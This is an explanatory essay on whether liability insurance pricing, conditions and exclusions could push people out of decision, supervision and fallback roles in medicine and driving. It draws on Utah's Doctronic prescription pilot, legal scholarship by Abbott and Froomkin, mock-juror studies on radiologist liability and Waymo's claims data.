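# Whether insurance markets could push humans out of control roles

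## How liability insurance puts a price on who makes a decision

Liability insurance pays when the insured is legally responsible for harm to someone else. Doctors buy it against claims from injured patients, and trucking firms against claims after a crash. The price, or premium, depends on the losses the insurer expects, which depend in part on who does the work. AI systems can now do some tasks that only people used to do, so insurers can charge different premiums depending on whether a person or a machine does the task. If insuring the person costs more, employers and individuals have a reason to use the machine instead. Enough such choices could move a whole class of decisions from people to machines without any legislature voting on it.

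One small example is Utah, where residents have been able to renew some prescriptions since January 2026 through Doctronic, an AI service that questions the patient about the medicine and sends the renewal to a pharmacy. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient picks from a list of about 190 medicines and pays $4. A video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39, according to the company's figure in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

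Under that agreement, doctors check the renewals of the first 250 patients before anything reaches a pharmacy, check those of the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fortune (2026) that the count of 250 runs separately for each category of medicine. Doctors also take over cases outside the guidelines and any patient who asks for a human. So far the AI has decided little on its own. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order, and company data cited by Nonalgorithmic show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January through September.

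If a prescription renewal harms someone, the doctor who signed it normally pays. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself, but its terms of service included a clause that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials proposed deleting the waiver and lifting the cap for claims over renewals, reasoning that the AI is in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

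An insurer has already priced coverage for a machine that renews blood-pressure prescriptions, as insurers have long done for doctors. If covering the machine costs less, a clinic might soon stop paying doctors to do renewals.

### What goes into a premium

Liability insurers have little to sell unless the law holds someone responsible for harm. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most relevant rules. Under negligence, the usual rule for drivers and doctors, people pay for harm they cause if they took less care than the law requires (the standard of care). Under products liability, a commercial seller pays for harm from a defective product, however careful the seller was. Weil and colleagues expect liability for road crashes to move from negligence towards products liability as cars take over the driving. The cost of insurance would then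 shift from drivers to manufacturers, who can recover it through car prices.

That move has hardly begun in American medicine. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most states the care provider is still liable when an AI tool is used. He also describes a standoff between hospitals and the leading AI laboratories over who will be liable for autonomous agents. Who is liable has a limited effect on the clinic's costs, because the clinic pays for the machine's expected mistakes through either its own premium or the price of the machine, unless a disclaimer like Doctronic's leaves the patient to bear them.

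The insurer starts from the expected loss, which is the frequency of claims times their severity (the average cost of a claim). One claim in every 20,000 jobs, at $400,000 a claim, gives an expected loss of $20 per job. Frequency and severity can move in opposite directions, as they did in American trucking. According to FleetOwner's *ATRI releases insurance cost research to help fleets manage risk*, crash rates for heavy trucks fell by 2.6 percent from 2021 to 2024, while the cost of liability premiums rose by 18.6 percent. Crashes had become more expensive. Firms surveyed by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI) reported a 33.1 percent rise in liability losses per mile. A safer machine could therefore still cost more to insure if juries award more against the company that built it than against a tired driver.

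On top of the expected loss comes the loading, which is whatever the insurer adds for costs, profit and uncertainty. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write the premium for an AI agent's work as

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

where E[L] is the expected loss that the insurer would have to pay, θ is a proportional loading, and the last term adds a charge for the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. The expected loss in their formula already allows for the contract. The insurer pays only the part of a loss above the deductible (the first slice, which the customer bears) and below the policy limit, and they discount it further where the evidence tying the loss to the agent is weak.

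New machines attract a heavy loading for two good reasons. The first is that insurers have little data on them. About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is weak evidence of safety. Even if the AI had completed 600 renewals without harm, that would rule out only rates of harm above about one in 200, at 95 percent confidence. A malpractice insurer needs to know about far lower rates.

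The other reason is that copies of a machine fail together. A careless doctor harms her own patients, but a bad update to a model that runs in a thousand clinics can bring claims from all of them in the same week. An insurer ordinarily reduces its risk by signing up more customers, because their losses average out. Xu and colleagues show that with a common failure of probability q, the variance of the average loss levels off at q(1 − q) times the square of the difference between the average loss with the failure and without it, however many customers there are. Someone has to hold capital against this remaining risk, and the customer pays for it.

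The price also depends on how the insurer groups its customers. Under class rating, every member of a group pays the same price, based on the group's average losses. Under experience rating, the insurer adjusts the price to the customer's own record. Most policies mix the two. Class rating costs little to run but is unfair to customers who are safer than their group's average. Xu and colleagues simulated this problem for AI with a portfolio of customers who used the same agent for different work and paid one flat price. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 for each monitored task, while financial firms got a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The figures come from a simulator because insurers have no claims history for such agents yet.

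People could face the same unfairness. If insurers start to put human decision-makers in one class and machines in another, a careful doctor will pay higher premiums because of careless ones unless she can show her own record.

Both kinds of rating rely on a measured loss rate, the number or cost of claims recorded per mile, scan or job, which can differ from the true risk. If a machine handles the easy cases and hands the difficult ones to a doctor, an insurer who compared their records without adjusting for the mix of patients would conclude that the doctor was more dangerous. In Utah the adjustment would be substantial, because the AI has completed so few requests by itself.

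A policy also contains terms, which can matter more than its price. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover, while a condition makes cover depend on something the customer does. Insurers have long used both. Lior (2023), in *Innovating Liability*, describes how British fire insurers responded to the first textile mills. From the 1790s, premiums often failed to cover the losses because of the mills' size and crowding. The insurers collected new data, raised prices, and influenced the mills' materials and design.

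Customers often cannot avoid this by going without insurance. Lior counts 49 US states, plus the District of Columbia, that require car owners to carry liability insurance. These laws are meant to protect victims, since few drivers who cause a $400,000 injury could pay for it. Hospitals also commonly require the doctors who practise there to hold malpractice cover by contract, and shippers require the same of the trucking firms they hire for liability cover. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance too, according to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Compulsory cover gives insurers a good deal of power. If a job requires insurance and every insurer declines to sell it, the job stops, much as if a licensing board had forbidden it.

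### Price, condition and refusal

A control role is a position in which a person makes a consequential decision, supervises the system that makes it, or takes over when that system fails. In the Utah pilot, a doctor who renews a prescription herself is the decider, one who checks the AI's renewals is a supervisor, and one who receives the cases the AI cannot handle is the fallback. The same doctor could fill all three roles, but an insurer has different reasons for valuing each.

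The decider's mistakes are the easiest to price because they lead directly to claims. A supervisor's value to the insurer lies in the errors she catches, which the insurer can estimate by comparing claims with and without review. A fallback operator's value is harder to estimate because she may act only once in three years, when the system goes down, and the rest of the time her presence doesn't affect the claims data an insurer would use to calculate a discount. If she is useful only in rare disasters, ordinary pricing will tend to undervalue her.

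Insurers can affect any of these roles in three ways. They can change the price, as some car insurers now do by charging less per mile while the car drives itself. They can set a condition, such as requiring a person to approve the AI's output. Or they can refuse coverage, either by adding an exclusion or by not selling the policy at all. In 2025 and 2026, some insurers of other kinds of work excluded AI, and some asked for human sign-off.

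Each of the three can also favour machines over people. An insurer that now requires a human signature on a machine's reading of a scan might in ten years require a machine's check on a human reading. It might also exclude losses that follow when a person overrides the machine. An insurer favours whichever arrangement it can price at a profit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Lior suggests that whether insurers will cover a new technology depends on their prospects of profit, on present and expected regulation, and on the chance that one event will trigger many policies at once. At present, uncertainty and the risk of many systems failing together count heavily against AI.

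Price leaves the buyer more choice than the other two do. A clinic that faces a higher premium for human decisions can pay it and carry on, but one whose policy requires a reviewer has to employ one, regardless of the cost, or give up the policy.

### When a buyer drops the person

For price, the rule of displacement is short. A buyer drops the person when

(person's pay + premium) − (machine's cost + premium) > the value the buyer places on having a human decide.

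The closest published version comes from Xu and colleagues, who hold that automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. They treat human review as one such control, justified exactly when the claims it is expected to prevent would cost at least as much as the review. Their test does not separately count the value of having a human make the decision, though counting it could justify review that costs more than the claims it prevents.

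The value a buyer places on having a human decide might reflect the risk of losing patients to another clinic, the owner's conscience, or the embarrassment of a newspaper story. A law that requires a human signature makes that value effectively infinite. But it is always the buyer's value, so a patient who would much rather have a doctor decide affects the result only if the clinic loses her business or cares what she wants. Nobody in the transaction is paying on behalf of society at large.

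In this invented example, a clinic has scans to read, and each successful liability claim costs $400,000. A radiologist can read each scan alone, a machine can read it alone, or the machine can read it and a human reviewer can check the result.

| Who reads the scan | Work | Claims | Expected loss | Loading | Premium | Total per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $30 | 1 in 20,000 | $20 | 30% | $26.00 | $56.00 |
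| Machine alone | $5 | 1 in 40,000 | $10 | 60% | $16.00 | $21.00 |
| Machine plus reviewer | $20 | 1 in 50,000 | $8 | 30% | $10.40 | $30.40 |

Using the machine alone costs $35 less per scan than using the radiologist alone. Of that difference, $25 is pay and $10 is insurance premiums. A clinic that values a human reading at less than $25 a scan would drop the radiologist even if the premiums were equal, and one that values it at more than $35 would keep her despite the higher premium. Insurance changes the decision only for clinics that value a human reading at between $25 and $35, which may be many or few.

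The machine does not have to be safer than the radiologist to be cheaper overall, because the saving on wages can outweigh a higher premium. With the same 60 percent loading, it stays cheaper until it produces about one claim in 12,500 scans, roughly 1.6 times the radiologist's rate. At these prices, the premium discourages automation only weakly.

The reviewer costs $15 per scan but cuts the premium from $16 to $10.40, a saving of $5.60. Her net cost is therefore $9.40 per scan, and the clinic keeps her only if it values her check at more than that. Without insurance, it would have to value her check at more than $15. Insurance thus strengthens the case for keeping the reviewer, whereas it strengthened the case for the machine over the lone radiologist.

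The machine's premium is 1.6/40,000 of the payout, and with human review it is 1.3/50,000. The difference is 0.0014 percent of the payout, so the saving covers the reviewer's $15 cost only when payouts exceed about $1.07 million. Review therefore pays for itself where mistakes are very expensive, roughly as one would hope, though the threshold is high.

It may also rise. More than half of the $5.60 comes from the gap between the two loadings, which reflects the insurer's doubts about a machine nobody checks. Suppose that after some years of data the insurer loads both at 30 percent, although neither the reviewer nor the machine has become any worse at the job. The machine's premium then falls to $13, the reviewer saves only $2.60, and payouts have to exceed about $2.3 million before she pays for herself.

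Data of that kind will come faster for machines than for people. As a rule of thumb, an insurer needs about 100 claims to know a claim rate to within 20 percent. At the machine's rate, that takes 4 million scans, which a product used in hundreds of hospitals could complete fairly quickly. At the human rate, it takes 2 million, and a radiologist who reads 10,000 scans a year would need two centuries. Even if she is very good, she can hardly prove it through her claims record, so she keeps paying the premium for her class. Each major update makes the machine to some degree a new one with no record, but experience rating still looks like a better deal for software than for any one person.

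If the insurer sets a condition instead of a price, and covers the machine only with a reviewer, the $21 option of using the machine alone disappears. The clinic then chooses between $56 for the lone radiologist and $30.40 for the machine with a reviewer. The reviewer keeps her job even at a clinic that places no value on human judgement, but the lone radiologist is no better off than before.

If no insurer will cover the machine alone, a large hospital group can still use it by carrying the risk itself. The group's expected cost would be $15 a scan ($5 for work and $10 for losses), less than the insured price because it pays no loading. A small clinic that one $400,000 claim could ruin cannot do this, nor can anyone who must hold a policy by law or contract. An exclusion would therefore keep humans in place at small practices first, and where cover is compulsory.

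### How much insurance weighs in a real trade

In the invented clinic, premiums make up 46 percent of the cost of the human reading and 76 percent of the cost of the machine's. Their share can be much smaller in real businesses. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) puts liability and cargo premiums for American trucks at 10.6 cents per mile in 2025. FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* gives the total cost of running a truck as $2.336 per mile, including $1.028 for the driver's wages and benefits. Insurance is therefore about 4.5 percent of the cost, and the driver about 44 percent.

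Premiums understate what crashes cost, especially for large firms. ATRI also counts what fleets pay out of pocket through deductibles or self-insurance. For fleets of more than 1,000 trucks, these payments came to 5.4 cents per mile, compared with 7.6 cents in premiums, and litigation cost another 3.6 cents. The total is 16.6 cents, about 7 percent of the industry's average cost per mile. Premiums may well rise, since ATRI reports that commercial vehicle insurers have lost money in nine of the last ten years.

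Even if a driverless truck never crashed and cost nothing to insure, the average trucking firm would save only 10.6 cents a mile on premiums. It would save nearly ten times as much by not paying a driver, before the cost of the equipment and of whoever monitors the truck remotely. A firm that can lawfully run trucks without drivers will decide mainly on wages. On these figures, the price of insurance alone appears to have little influence on whether firms keep people in paid roles. But an insurer could still keep someone in the cab by requiring it or by refusing to cover driverless trucks, because a firm cannot run a truck without the insurance it must have.

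Someone who drives her own car doesn't pay a driver, so her calculation leaves out wages, the largest item in the trucking firm's. She weighs the premium for driving herself against the machine's cost, its premium, the time it would free and how she feels about driving. Any financial reason to switch therefore has to come mostly from the difference in premiums.

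## Up to 2019: the legal argument that human judgement would become the costly choice

A liability insurer's expected payouts depend on what courts count as careless, and that can change when a safer device appears. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) traces this point to *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeal from 1932. In 1928 a tug of that name sailed the Atlantic without a working radio, so its crew could not hear storm warnings. The trial court found that a radio would probably have averted the loss that followed. The owners could argue that coastal vessels had no settled custom of carrying radios, which courts sometimes accepted as a full defence. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence, noting that a suitable radio was cheap, that some operators already had one, and that a whole trade might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

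Hand later turned the test into arithmetic, in the *Carroll Towing* case of 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. The right-hand side is an expected loss, which is also where an insurer starts. In the invented clinic of the previous section, a radiologist working alone produced $20 of expected claims per scan, and the machine cost $5. If a second reading by the machine would cut that $20 by more than $5, and claims are a fair measure of harm, Hand's formula makes it negligent for her to work without it.

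Unlike a radio, which only informs the captain, an autopilot steers, and a court can examine a pilot's decision to take back the controls. Cooling and Herbers (1983), in *Considerations in Autopilot Litigation*, wrote that a court may infer negligence from evidence that the pilot "switched from automatic pilot to manual in a crisis situation". Froomkin and colleagues quote the sentence in a footnote as a sign of how the law might come to treat doctors.

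The word "may" leaves the pilot room to explain herself, and aviation law also supports human control. Federal rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, and a court held in 1949 that those in charge of a plane under "robot control" must keep a constant lookout. A pilot can therefore be at fault for taking over or for failing to watch. Whatever effect the inference had in court, it had not removed pilots from the cockpit by 2019, because regulators still required a human pilot there for the whole flight.

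### Abbott's case for judging people against machines

Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that the law should push people towards using machines once the machines were safer. He started from the view that tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) exists mainly to prevent accidents. In his account, American law instead discouraged the switch to machines. A human driver is liable only for negligence, but the maker of a driving system faces products liability, a form of strict liability, which means that nobody has to prove carelessness. If the driver and the machine otherwise cost a firm the same, this difference in liability gives the firm a reason to use the driver.

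Abbott explains his remedy with three crane accidents. In the first, an operator misjudges the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by, and the operator is liable in negligence. In the second, a crane tips over in normal use, and its manufacturer is strictly liable. In the third, a computer running the crane makes the same mistake as the operator. The law treats the third case like the second, but Abbott would treat it like the first, because the computer has taken over a person's task and made the kind of mistake a person makes. The computer's maker would then pay only if the computer had acted carelessly. To qualify for this easier rule, the maker would have to prove that the machine was safer than a person on average.

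Lighter liability gives makers less reason to improve their machines, but Abbott accepts this because, while many people still drive, the quickest way to save lives is to get them to stop. Suppose a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles, a self-driving car causes one per billion, and each covers 10 billion miles. Together they cause 110 deaths. Making the self-driving car ten times safer reduces the total to 101, while replacing the human driver with a second self-driving car like the original reduces it to 20.

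Abbott then applies the comparison to people. Once a machine is safer and practical to use, he would have courts ask what the machine would have done in the defendant's place. For example, a driver going 40 miles an hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. Under present law, the jury asks whether a reasonable driver could have stopped. Under Abbott's rule, the child's family could show that the same model under automatic control stops in about 100 feet, and the driver would be liable even if she was sober, alert and quick to react. Abbott admits that this looks harsh. Every driver would fall short of a good enough machine, but he points out that courts have refused since 1837 to lower the standard for people of less than average ability. In 1919, one held a 77-year-old with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a boy.

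Abbott limits the rule. Courts would not compare a defendant with a machine that did not exist at the time, that she could not get, or that cost too much. They also would not make the comparison where other interests came first, as when a regulation requires a human operator. People could still drive at their own risk, which Abbott prefers to a ban because some people value that freedom.

The pressure would reach drivers through insurance. Abbott expects premiums to fall for self-driving cars once they are significantly safer, and "perhaps increase for human drivers", which would nudge cost-conscious people towards self-driving cars. Later in the article he is more definite, writing that under the computer standard, insurance for traditional cars would become prohibitively expensive compared with insurance for self-driving ones.

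Self-driving cars don't make a human driver more dangerous, and they may avoid some crashes that her mistakes would otherwise cause. Her premium would rise only if something else changed, most obviously the legal standard. For example, an insurer might pay out in 60 of every 100 injury crashes involving its customers, because in the other 40 its driver was not careless. If courts held human drivers to a self-driving car's stopping distance and the insurer had to pay in 80, its expected loss would rise by a third even though nobody drove differently. Premiums could also rise if careful drivers switched to self-driving cars first, leaving a riskier group to insure. If neither happens, a human driver's premium stays the same while those who switch pay less, which gives her a reason to switch but doesn't make driving unaffordable.

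Abbott's evidence that machines were already safer was thin. He compared one known death in about 130 million miles on Tesla's Autopilot with roughly one per 100 million miles for human drivers. A single death is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate between one per 23 million miles and one per 5 billion. Tesla also expected its drivers to stay alert, so the record reflects driver and machine together. Abbott's own proposal would require better proof. If a maker had predicted one death per 200 million miles and the injured person's lawyers showed one per 50 million, strict liability would return.

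### How malpractice law could get there by itself

Abbott wanted to change the law, while Froomkin and colleagues, two law professors and a computer scientist, worried about what would happen if it stayed the same. They assume that a machine will one day beat doctors at some kind of diagnosis by a statistically significant margin, and they mostly discuss specialties like radiology, where another doctor still sees the patient. Their assumption was plausible, since in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

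Froomkin and colleagues start with the standard of care. Courts began to require X-rays for suspected fractures soon after the technology arrived. Automated defibrillators became standard for first responders in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. They expect diagnostic software to become standard at least as easily, because a hospital does not need to buy a large machine or find room for it. Any clinic that can digitise a scan can send it away for analysis, so a rural doctor could no longer argue that only city hospitals have the equipment. They predict that every insurer and hospital would soon require the software, at first as an assistant to the doctor.

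At this stage costs go up, since the hospital pays for both the doctor and the machine. It saves money once fewer doctors each check more cases. The checks get quicker and shallower, but each doctor's liability probably stays the same. Froomkin and colleagues use researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase and call such a doctor a moral "crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. They see three possible outcomes: the doctors rebel, their insurance takes up much of the savings, or the machine becomes so reliable that insurers and hospitals push the doctors out of the process.

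Froomkin and colleagues write that when a machine has a better record than the doctor working alongside it, overriding it means taking "a terrible malpractice risk", and that insurers will be "loath to permit such decisions". If the patient comes to harm, a doctor who followed the machine can say that she met the standard of care, but one who overrode it has to explain why she thought she knew better.

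An example with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure could be. A doctor is 60 percent sure that treatment A is right, but the machine recommends B. The wrong choice would do the same harm either way, so the patient should get A. Suppose juries find against 60 percent of doctors who wrongly override the machine, but only 15 percent of those who follow it into a mistake. Overriding then carries a 24 percent chance of an adverse verdict (0.4 × 0.6), and following carries a 9 percent chance (0.6 × 0.15). The doctor would have to be more than 80 percent sure of A before overriding became safer for her. If she is between 50 and 80 percent sure, overriding is better for the patient but riskier for her and her insurer.

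Fewer jobs for specialists would mean fewer people training as specialists. Students would avoid the field, and medical schools would hire teachers in other subjects. The evidence in 2019 was mixed. In a survey of students at 17 Canadian medical schools, many said fear of AI put them off radiology, but in the American residency match of 2017–2018 the share applying to diagnostic radiology was the highest since 2010. Froomkin and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether working doctors would lose their skill, which researchers have since been able to test.

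### A machine with nobody left to correct it

The last step in the argument concerns training data. Developers at the time trained most diagnostic systems on images that panels of doctors had labelled. When a sharper scanner comes out, a person who could spot a tumour in the old images can usually spot it in the new ones, but the new images are a different kind of input for the machine, so someone has to label a fresh set. If the specialty has shrunk, few people can do that. Developers could sometimes scan each patient with both devices and let the old system label the new images. This is harmless with photographs of skin, but with CT scans it would expose many patients to extra radiation.

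The problem gets worse if machines choose the treatment too. A system that always prescribes a drug for a certain cancer produces no data on what radiation would have done. If the drug cures 60 percent of these patients and radiation would have cured 70, the records show only the 60 percent, and nobody has a reason to look further. Froomkin and colleagues call the result a diagnostic monoculture. They argue that nobody could be confident the machine was still good or still improving, though they do not predict that it must get worse. With slow-growing tumours, they add, its mistakes might take years to show.

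Doctors have a milder version of the same problem, since it is unethical to leave patients with deadly diseases untreated for comparison. But doctors prescribe different treatments for the same condition, and those differences show up in the data. Correcting a machine requires variety in treatment and someone to check the results. Clinical trials could supply both without a full-sized profession, provided that someone pays for them and still knows enough to choose what to test. The worry about labels is more dated than the worry about treatment, because many current models learn a great deal from unlabelled data before they are trained on any labelled examples.

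Froomkin and colleagues do not consider how the monoculture would affect insurers' accounts. To win a malpractice case, a patient generally needs an expert to testify to what a competent doctor would have done. If the remaining experts had all learned their trade from the same machine, few of them could say that it was wrong. Claims would fall, and premiums with them, although patients were no better off, and the measured loss rate would look best where nobody could check it independently.

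### Custom, unusual patients and wages

The claim that malpractice law will force doctors to use the machine is weaker in some states than in others. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, courts should not defer to custom, but for a long time they made an exception for medicine and let doctors defend themselves by showing that they did what their colleagues did. According to a 2000 count quoted by Froomkin and colleagues, a dozen states had expressly abandoned this deference, and nine more had redefined the standard as that of a reasonable doctor. By 2009, almost half the states had an objective standard of reasonable care. In the others, a radiologist who reads scans without the machine could still argue that most radiologists do the same.

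Custom protects doctors who don't use the machine only while most of their profession doesn't use it either. Once the majority do, the same rule counts against those who don't, so custom slows the change at first and speeds it up later. Even without the custom rule, judges have seldom wanted to overrule doctors. One exception came in 1974, when the Supreme Court of Washington held that an ophthalmologist should have given a cheap glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. Critics attacked the decision, and no other court followed it directly.

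Courts have also erred in the other direction. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heart during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined these findings, but the malpractice verdicts continued, and hospitals came to use the monitors in about 85 percent of American births. So a machine could become the legal standard because of an early reputation for being better, and could remain the standard after losing that reputation. Froomkin and colleagues assume it would have to be "demonstrably better".

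Another difficulty is that a machine can be better on average but worse for some patients. Froomkin and colleagues mention a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Such patients had survived well in its data because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. The invented figures below show what would be lost by always following the better reader. They cover 1,000 patients with a serious disease, 950 with its common form and 50 with a rare one.

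| Who reads the scan | Missed, common form | Missed, rare form | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 38 | 5 | 43 |
| Machine | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Machine for the common form, doctor for the rare one | 19 | 5 | 24 |

The machine gets 14 more patients right than the doctor but misses twice as many of the rare cases. Dividing the work between them is best if anyone can tell beforehand which patients each would handle better. Froomkin and colleagues think that doctors could learn to distrust the machine for particular groups of patients, but that people outside the system would have to identify those groups first, because a machine is unlikely to pick them out unless someone has defined them.

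Whether the law allows this division depends on what a court compares. Abbott gives the example of a driver who skids on black ice, where a self-driving car is only half as safe as a person. If the court compares her driving with the machine's, she is probably not liable, because the machine would have crashed too. If it asks whether she should have been driving at all, she is liable, because self-driving cars are safer in general. Abbott chooses the first comparison for this reason. It would also protect a doctor who keeps the rare cases for herself, though it would help less with her premium under class rating.

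Both articles concede that cost savings could produce the same result without legal pressure. Abbott writes that tort liability alone will not decide whether automation happens. Froomkin and colleagues think that even a law excusing doctors from using the machine would not save their jobs, because hospitals and insurers would still want the savings. The median radiologist earned about $400,000 in 2015, and in the invented clinic, too, most of the saving came from wages. In most paid work, then, negligence law probably affects how quickly machines replace people more than whether they do.

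Liability could matter more for people who keep their jobs. A hospital can save wages by dismissing a radiologist, but if it keeps her, it pays the same wages whether or not she overrides the machine. Its liability can depend on whether she does, which gives it a reason to care. A hospital could keep every radiologist on the payroll while each of them learned to sign whatever the machine produced, and employment figures would not reveal the change. That is why Froomkin and colleagues want the standard of care to require meaningful review by a doctor as well as the machine.

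### What mock jurors do with a doctor who disagrees

The argument about overrides depends on how jurors would treat a doctor who goes against the machine, and in 2019 Froomkin and colleagues could only guess. Researchers have since run experiments in which people act as jurors. A team led by Grayson Baird of Brown University published one in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The team recruited 1,334 US adults. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that each participant read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and whom the patient or family had sued. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

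The versions differed in what the AI had found. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a post by AZmed, which sells AI radiology software, reports that 50.0 percent of participants found against the radiologist when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, and 72.9 percent did when the AI had caught it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5 and 78.7 percent. The radiologist had made the same mistake each time, so the AI's correct answer alone added about 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 15 for lung cancer.

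The penalty disappeared when participants learned how often the AI was wrong. Among those told that half of the AI's alarms were false, 48.8 percent found against the radiologist over the brain bleed, compared with 72.9 percent of those not told. The lower figure was about the same as when the AI had also missed the bleed. In that case, telling participants how many of the AI's all-clears were wrong lowered the share from a half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

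A follow-up study by researchers from Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, examined how the radiologist's way of working affected judgements of liability. The researchers gave 282 participants one of two accounts of a brain bleed that the AI had flagged but the radiologist had missed. In one account, she looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75 percent found a breach of duty after the single look, compared with 53 percent after two, according to Penn State Health News's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). With about 140 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from 11 to 33 points.

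These results support Froomkin and colleagues only in part. Participants did judge a doctor more harshly for departing from a machine that turned out to be right. But they were much more forgiving when they had a reason to doubt the machine, or when the doctor had visibly formed her own view and then reconsidered it. A hospital can help create both conditions, for example by keeping records of the AI's error rates and paying for a second reading. A radiologist with a growing backlog of scans has little time for a second reading, though.

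The experiments also cover only disagreements in which the doctor missed something. A radiologist who overrules the machine's all-clear and orders another test may annoy the patient and waste money, but if she is wrong, she probably hasn't caused the kind of harm that leads to a lawsuit. Froomkin and colleagues note that missed findings are the errors most likely to bring malpractice claims in radiology. Fear of liability should therefore make doctors reluctant to dismiss findings the machine flags, but do little to discourage them from adding their own. A radiologist worried about being sued can most easily protect herself by reporting whatever either she or the machine finds, which sends more healthy people for tests.

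The experiments are better evidence about what sways people than about how often doctors will lose, so an insurer would want to see real verdicts before using any of these percentages to set premiums. The participants read a short scenario, knew that the patient had come to harm, and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other, and many claims settle before any jury hears them.

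### Who pays for the machine's mistakes in 2026

Both articles expected the company that supplies a machine to bear much of the responsibility for the machine's errors. Makers and sellers would pay under either of Abbott's rules, and Froomkin and colleagues thought the threat of product liability claims would make suppliers careful. By 2026 some lawyers doubted this. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall who works on malpractice litigation, told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that companies developing AI tools "will have a stronger hand in the process" and would probably be better able "to immunize themselves from liability". Doctronic tried to do this with its malpractice disclaimer.

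If Sheppard is right, the comparison between human and machine premiums will be skewed from the start. When a machine misses a tumour and a radiologist signs the report, the claim goes on her record, while the supplier's record stays clean and its insurance stays cheap. An insurer who later compared the two would find many claims against radiologists who work with AI and very few against the companies that supply it. Unless someone had recorded whose mistake led to each claim, the radiologists would appear to be the expensive part of the arrangement, even though the machine's errors caused some of that expense.

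## 2023 to 2026: driving, where insurers began to charge less when the machine drives

Driving is the first job for which insurers have a large record of claims against machines to compare with the record for people. Waymo, which started as Google's self-driving car project, opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. Nobody sits in the driver's seat, so victims claim against the company. The machine's mistakes therefore don't end up on a person's record, whereas a diagnostic program's mistakes can end up on a radiologist's.

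Engineers grade driving automation by level. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they drive themselves without supervision, within set limits of place and weather. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. The best evidence that machines crash less than people comes from Level 4 cars, but the discounts some insurers now give private drivers are for Level 2 systems.

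### The claims against Waymo

In 2023 Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. They divided the claims against Waymo by the miles its cars had driven, and divided claims on private cars in the same zip codes by an estimate of how far those cars travel in a year. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), the driverless cars had no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, which comes to three claims over the study's 3.8 million miles. Human drivers had 3.26 property-damage claims per million miles.

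The same paper objects that the estimate of human mileage may be inaccurate. If people had driven 20 percent further than Swiss Re estimated, the human rate would drop to 2.72 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 76 to 71 percent. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of four to eliminate the advantage.

A second study by the two companies covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the results as nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, 88 and 92 percent below the human rates in the same areas. At those human rates, the same distance would have produced about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. With only two injury claims, the true injury rate could be anywhere from 1 to 29 percent of the human rate, but even 29 percent would be a large improvement. Since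 robotaxis are new cars and many private cars are old, the researchers also compared Waymo with people driving recent models that had driver-assistance features. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 percent.

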